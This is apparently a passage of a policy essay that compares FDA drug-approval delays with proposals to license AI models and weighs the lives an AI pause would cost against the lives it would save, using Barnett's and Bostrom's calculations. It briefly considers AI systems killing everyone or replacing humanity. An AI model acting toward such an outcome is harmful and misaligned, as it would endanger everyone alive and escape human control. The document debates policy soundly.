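Type 2 errors are sometimes discovered too. Critics found the drug lag by comparing the US with other countries, but that works only if another country approves first.

### From a bias to a body count

If officials lean towards delay, a somewhat faster or more lenient FDA would save lives. Abolishing approval might not, because an agency can be too strict and still prevent more deaths than it causes. To show that abolition would save lives, critics need to count both the deaths approval causes and the deaths it prevents. Gieringer tried to do this, but his figure for accidents came from countries with looser rules rather than no rules.

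Other counts are rougher. The FDA took more than three years to approve interleukin-2, a treatment for advanced kidney cancer, largely because the drug killed about 5 percent of the patients who took it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute assumes that it would have helped 10 percent of the people who died of the disease in those years, and concludes that the delay may have contributed to more than 3,000 deaths. But the benefit in trials was a remission of at least six months in 15 to 20 percent of patients, so many of the 3,000 might have lived longer without being cured.

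A better approach is to work out how strict the FDA should be for each disease. Tabarrok describes a paper by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, using data on the deaths and disability each disease causes. The usual standard for a trial allows a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Montazerhodjat and Lo put the best figure for pancreatic cancer at 27.9 percent, because patients who are almost certain to die have little to lose by trying a drug that may not work. For prostate cancer they put it at 1.2 percent, which makes the usual standard slightly too lax.

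These results suggest that the FDA is much too strict about some of the deadliest diseases, but fear of blame may not be the reason. Any single standard will be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others, even if the officials who apply it aren't worried about their careers.

### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Proposals to approve AI models the way the FDA approves drugs go back several years. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable systems. The White House began considering the idea in 2026, when officials became worried about models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that could help people attack computer networks. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration might order a process for releasing such models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA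 drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

The Abundance Institute, a think tank that opposes AI licensing, answered with the graveyard argument in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Out of Control. The essay discusses beta blockers and then the AIDS protest, and says officials are blamed for side effects but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who die because of delays. It puts the toll of FDA delays "in the tens of thousands per decade". Gieringer summarized his own result in almost the same words, but the essay does not name him. It also says propranolol was approved for angina in 1978, but the correct year is 1973.

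The institute also argues that approval would be far too slow for AI, since drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often replaced after 10 to 15 months. But research and trials take up most of a drug's development time, and the FDA's own review now takes about 10 months. A review of that length would still seriously delay AI models. By Gieringer's reasoning, the public would always be nearly one generation of models behind.

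Deaths from delaying an AI model are much harder to estimate than deaths from delaying a drug. Before the FDA approved timolol for heart attack patients, a trial had measured how well it prevented deaths. No such trial exists for an unreleased general-purpose model, which people might use to read medical scans or to break into a hospital's computers.

Medical AI is easier to study, and the FDA already regulates it as a medical device. According to RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), one program that reads chest X-rays can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorized for only five in the United States. This resembles the old drug lag, and researchers could estimate the harm by comparing patients in different countries. We can't tell from the number of missing findings alone how many patients would have done better.

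The incentives in AI policy also differ from those Klein and Tabarrok describe. They say that drug companies avoid antagonizing the FDA, which has power over their products. AI companies had no comparable regulator to fear. Though the patients who might die because of a delayed model may be invisible, the leaders of companies that would lose money could complain directly to the president. On May 21 Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order because, he said, it "could have been a blocker". The draft was voluntary, and its main provision would have given the government access to the most advanced models for 90 days before launch. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks had each spoken to Trump in the hours before, Görgen (2026) writes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*.

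An order Trump signed on June 2 says that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. It also provides for a government benchmark to detect dangerous capabilities, and *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that a mandatory system would need one.

By July the Cato Institute, which had published Gieringer's paper four decades earlier, was complaining that AI models already needed government approval in practice. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, describes how the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not enforce this rule, so it shut the models down. Fable came back weeks later with new restrictions. Londoño calls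 this "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it may be worse than the FDA, which at least follows an established process and has to decide on technical grounds.

Londoño's claim that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had been assured that it was safe, and the government restricted it anyway. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Gieringer could work from published trials and approval times, but the draft order that Trump abandoned in May would have left much of the testing to the National Security Agency. The public cannot see that agency's evaluations, as Görgen notes, which would make deaths from delay even harder to count.

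Londoño instead wants Congress to pass a law that sets clear standards for significant risks only and limits the regulators' power. Congress was already considering an alternative in July.

### The case for approval before release

Supporters of regulatory approval say it produces knowledge as well as delay. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, argues this in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers now largely decide for themselves what to test and what to publish. An approval system could make them show what a model is good for as well as whether it is safe. Critics of approval need such evidence to estimate how many people a delay would harm.

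Tabarrok answers that the FDA could provide information without banning anything, much like a consumer magazine. The disagreement is about whether companies would produce the evidence if they could sell the product without it. AI Now thinks they would not, because rich technology companies can treat fines as a normal business expense. It also finds that the FDA has much less power over a drug once the drug is on the market. AI Now's position is more convincing where the evidence is expensive to produce and might hurt sales, though a regulator could still require some tests without delaying the release.

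Approval is also more valuable when mistakes are hard to undo. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot get them back once other people have copied them. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, withdrawing it would not stop the disease. Klein and Tabarrok's reason for tolerating more Type 1 errors doesn't apply to these errors, because they do not correct themselves. How much this matters depends on how many models could do such damage, and most AI products could not.

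A disaster might also lead to more delay later. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* uses nuclear power as a cautionary example. Poor safety engineering led to accidents such as Chernobyl, and regulators then made the rules so strict that they held back a relatively safe source of energy. Similarly, the 1962 drug amendments went well beyond the problem that thalidomide had exposed. Screening that prevents a disaster may therefore also prevent years of excessive regulation, and Gieringer's count does not include this benefit.

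AI Now still does not endorse an FDA for AI. It thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications, where testers can check whether a product does its job. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model in advance, and according to AI Now's *Lessons from the FDA Model*, the makers of these models seldom make specific claims that a regulator could test. A regulator could avoid part of this difficulty by testing only for a few known dangers, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks. But its officials would then see evidence of the harm a model might do without evidence of how it might help patients, and they would have even less reason than the FDA to worry about delay.

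## Counting the lives an AI pause would cost and save

Gieringer's rule for drugs was that a year's delay loses a year's worth of saved lives. Anyone who expects AI to produce new medicines can apply the same rule to an AI pause, a deliberate halt or slowdown in development meant to gain time for safety work. The pause costs lives if it delays the medicines, and saves lives if it makes a catastrophe less likely. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the comparison is between two products:

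- Expected lives lost = length of the pause in years × deaths per year that AI would have prevented
- Expected lives saved = fall in the probability of catastrophe × number of people alive

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both made calculations of this kind. Neither cites Gieringer.

### Barnett's example

Barnett supposes that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it, which he considers optimistic. About 63 million people die each year, and the number should reach about 74 million by 2035, so he uses an average of 68 million a year. If AI-enabled medicine could have prevented all of these deaths, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths over the ten years. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 1 percent of 8.2 billion people, or 82 million. On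 these assumptions, the pause would lead to about eight times as many deaths as it would prevent.

The break-even risk reduction is the fall in risk at which a pause saves as many lives, on average, as are lost to the delay. For a ten-year pause, it is 680 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or 8.3 percentage points, which is 0.83 points per year. If the risk starts at 2 percent, no ten-year pause can break even, because eliminating the risk would save only 164 million people on average. A ten-year pause that halves the risk saves more lives than are lost only if the risk starts above about 17 percent.

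But these figures hold only if AI would have prevented every death in the world from the first day of the pause. If it would have prevented fewer, the break-even point is proportionally lower.

| Share of deaths AI would have prevented | Lives lost in a ten-year pause | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 680 million | 8.3 points |
| Half | 340 million | 4.1 points |
| A tenth | 68 million | 0.83 points |

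With a tenth, Barnett's own example favors the pause, by 82 million lives to 68 million.

He also treats a death from old age as comparable to a death in war, because he assumes that AI would greatly lengthen human life. If AI instead added ten years to each life, and the average person had 40 years left without it, people would lose 6.8 billion years of life to the pause, while a catastrophe would take 50 years from each of 8.2 billion people. The pause would then break even at about 1.7 percentage points, even if AI medicine reached everybody.

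Barnett was answering Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models. Nanda had argued that a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe was reason enough to work on preventing one, even without appealing to future generations. He conceded that this argument could not justify a long pause for a small reduction in risk, but he thought most safety work, such as research and better monitoring, involves much less of a trade-off. He also doubted that the world would pause without far stronger evidence of danger, and then probably for no more than 6 to 24 months. A pause of that length would break even if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, and there would be more risk to remove by the time such evidence appeared.

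Another of Barnett's critics thought that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk. A five-year pause would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points, so halving the risk would be enough if it started above roughly 8 percent. Barnett doubts that any delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. Nobody has measured how much a pause would reduce the risk, and the result depends on this more than on anything else in the formula except the share of deaths that AI would prevent.

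### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts life expectancy instead of deaths. He compares the launch of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, it raises life expectancy when

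(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true of any risk below about 97 percent. The limit is that high because 1,400 is much larger than 40. If AI medicine raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The inequality also compares launching now with never launching, and a patient can often wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore adds safety work that lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting costs lives at the ordinary death rate, so it pays only while the risk is falling fast enough to make up for them. His formula for the best waiting time is

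*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk at the start and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives zero or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The results below come from putting different values into the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
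|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow, and the work is soon finished if progress is fast.

The formula makes these waits too short because it assumes a constant death rate. For people to have an average of 40 years left, that rate must be 2.5 percent a year, three times the actual rate of 0.83 percent in Barnett's figures. Most people die old, so fewer would die during a short wait than the formula assumes. Using the actual rate lengthens the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to about ten years. The correct wait is probably a little shorter than that, since people now alive will die at a higher rate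 as they age, but it is still many times longer than eight months.

Bostrom's more detailed models allow for people who value the near future more than the distant future, or who would not bet their remaining years on a coin flip that might double them. Both changes generally make a longer wait optimal. He also lets the speed of safety work vary, because researchers can study only weaker predecessors until superintelligence exists. Once they have the system, they can test it directly and use it to help, so he expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of slower gains, then diminishing returns. Under many settings, the best plan is to build the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years.

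The pause he favors therefore corresponds to the FDA's review of a drug, when there is a finished product to test. This timing seems sensible, but the burst of progress is an assumption. If safety work needs new theory more than access to the system, an earlier pause could be just as useful.

### Forecasts in place of records

Gieringer's experts were partly guessing, but they were explaining a recorded fall in deaths. There is no such fall for AI yet, and the estimate of lives lost to a pause depends on medicines that nobody has invented.

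Those medicines would also need trials. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Epstein and Niazi expect AI to find promising molecules much faster but to do little to shorten the work of proving that they help patients, so trials and approval would limit how quickly new drugs arrive. Bostrom similarly thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to cut death rates quickly. In his basic model, though, the death rate falls immediately after a successful launch of superintelligence.

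Whether slow trials reduce the number of deaths an AI pause would cause depends on why they are slow. If every new drug takes eight years to test, a one-year pause still delays every drug by a year. But if hospitals can run only so many trials at once, AI may produce candidate drugs faster than anyone can test them, and researchers could work through the backlog during a pause. Gieringer's count had a similar problem with blood pressure pills. If trials are the bottleneck, speeding them up might save more lives than speeding up AI.

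There is even less evidence for estimating how many lives a pause would save. The worst drug disasters on Gieringer's list harmed thousands of people, not billions, and Americans learned of thalidomide's harms from Europe. Human extinction has no past cases to estimate a rate from, no country could learn from seeing it happen elsewhere first, and no one could reverse it.

The formula already accounts for the greater possible loss by multiplying the risk by the whole population, so the size of that loss doesn't automatically justify a pause. But a loss that large means experience can't correct the estimate of risk the way it can correct an estimate of drug accidents.

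### What a pause would stop

An AI pause might not stop AI as reliably as the FDA keeps unapproved drugs out of American pharmacies. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or to the military if the rules exempted national security. Computer hardware could keep improving, so that AI advanced abruptly when the pause ended. A pause that came too early might also make people less willing to accept one later. If any of this made a catastrophe more likely, the pause would increase expected deaths from catastrophe as well as deaths from delay.

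He worries less about a leading developer using its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But these leads are currently only a few months.

A pause could cause far fewer deaths than Barnett supposes if it exempted medical AI. Bostrom says that specialized AI might produce a medical breakthrough without superintelligence, and that this would be a reason to wait longer. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. It is uncertain how well an exemption could separate medical AI from dangerous AI, because the general-purpose models that might prove dangerous may also be the most useful in medicine.

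### Consent

Under Gieringer's "informed choice", patients could have avoided the risks of an unapproved drug by refusing it. He allowed an exception for drugs that harm other people, and AI falls under it because nobody could opt out of a global catastrophe.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in Bostrom's model. If people were asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would dismiss the question rather than answer 20 percent or even 1 percent.

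Barnett replies to such arguments that people's answers depend on how the question is framed. They might favor speed if they were told that AI would probably save their elderly relatives and that the risk of extinction was 1 or 2 percent. This is a fair objection to surveys, but not a reason to avoid asking people. A harder problem for Häggström is that a vote would not protect everyone either. As Bostrom points out, the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, and a majority that voted to wait would be making that choice for people too old or sick to wait.

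### Which lives count

Both calculations so far use a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) considers what follows if the lives of all possible future people count too. Galaxies last for billions of years, while a delay in technology lasts years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so on this view reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

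By that standard, a ten-year pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, compared with 8.3 points in the person-affecting calculation. This choice between moral views changes the result far more than any dispute about medical forecasts or safety research could. Bostrom recognized the difference in 2003, when he wrote that someone with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of extinction. In his 2026 paper, he works out only the person-affecting case and leaves the other for later. Häggström, who cares about future generations, thinks Bostrom should not have published only the calculation that favors haste.

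Barnett has two objections to the 2003 argument as a case for delaying AI. One is that it fits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid could end all civilization, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilization of their own, and their lives might be as valuable as ours. He concludes that the usual argument for delay rests on a preference for the human species. His critics answer that nobody knows whether such systems' lives would have any value, and that the systems would probably not care about the things people care about. Barnett replies that, given this uncertainty, their lives could also turn out to be valuable. He is right, but the 2003 argument treats a one-point cut in extinction risk as worth 10 million years of delay, so it would still hold even if AI civilization were worth 99 percent as much as ours.

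He also objects to the numbers themselves. If more than 10²³ possible people each carry significant weight, the eight billion alive today barely affect the total, and he rejects any moral view with that result. Many people would agree with him without holding a purely person-affecting view. Nanda points out that people care about their grandchildren and about humanity having a future, and that many regard death in old age as natural. Many intermediate views are possible. If the calculation included ten future people for every person alive now, the break-even point for a ten-year pause would fall from 8.3 points to about 0.75.

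People also dispute whether delaying a benefit is a harm. Barnett says that if someone blocked a cure for cancer and he then died of the disease, that person would have harmed him, just as if they had held a gun to his surgeon's head. A critic replied that the disease is to blame, and that people sue the factory whose pollution gave them cancer but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. The critic didn't object to saying that regulation leads to more deaths, only to calling it harmful, because people demand a stronger justification for harming someone than for failing to help.

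Barnett's comparison fits the FDA better than an AI pause. The FDA keeps a particular drug from patients who are waiting for it, while a pause would hold back systems that might later help discover a drug. The deaths should be counted in either case. But if harming people is worse than failing to save them, that difference supports a pause, because launching a system that killed everyone would clearly be a harm.

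### Distrust of regulators and support for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the best-known advocates of a government ban on AI development, even though he thinks governments do great damage by regulating. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, an essay for the Cato Institute's online magazine, he attributes his libertarian leanings to a long history of government incompetence, indifference and malevolence. He also took an early interest in the FDA's slowness to approve Omegaven, a treatment that could save infants' lives. *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story*, a blog essay about the delay, cites a book he began in 2016 as part of its evidence that the problem was widely known.

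Yet Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want countries to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They think building it any time soon would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, a ban that removed even a tenth of the risk would pass Barnett's test for a ten-year pause, and the risk might exceed Bostrom's limit of 97 percent. Yudkowsky has said he would exempt AI built only for biology and not trained on text from the internet, so his ban would still allow some of the medical research that Barnett fears losing.
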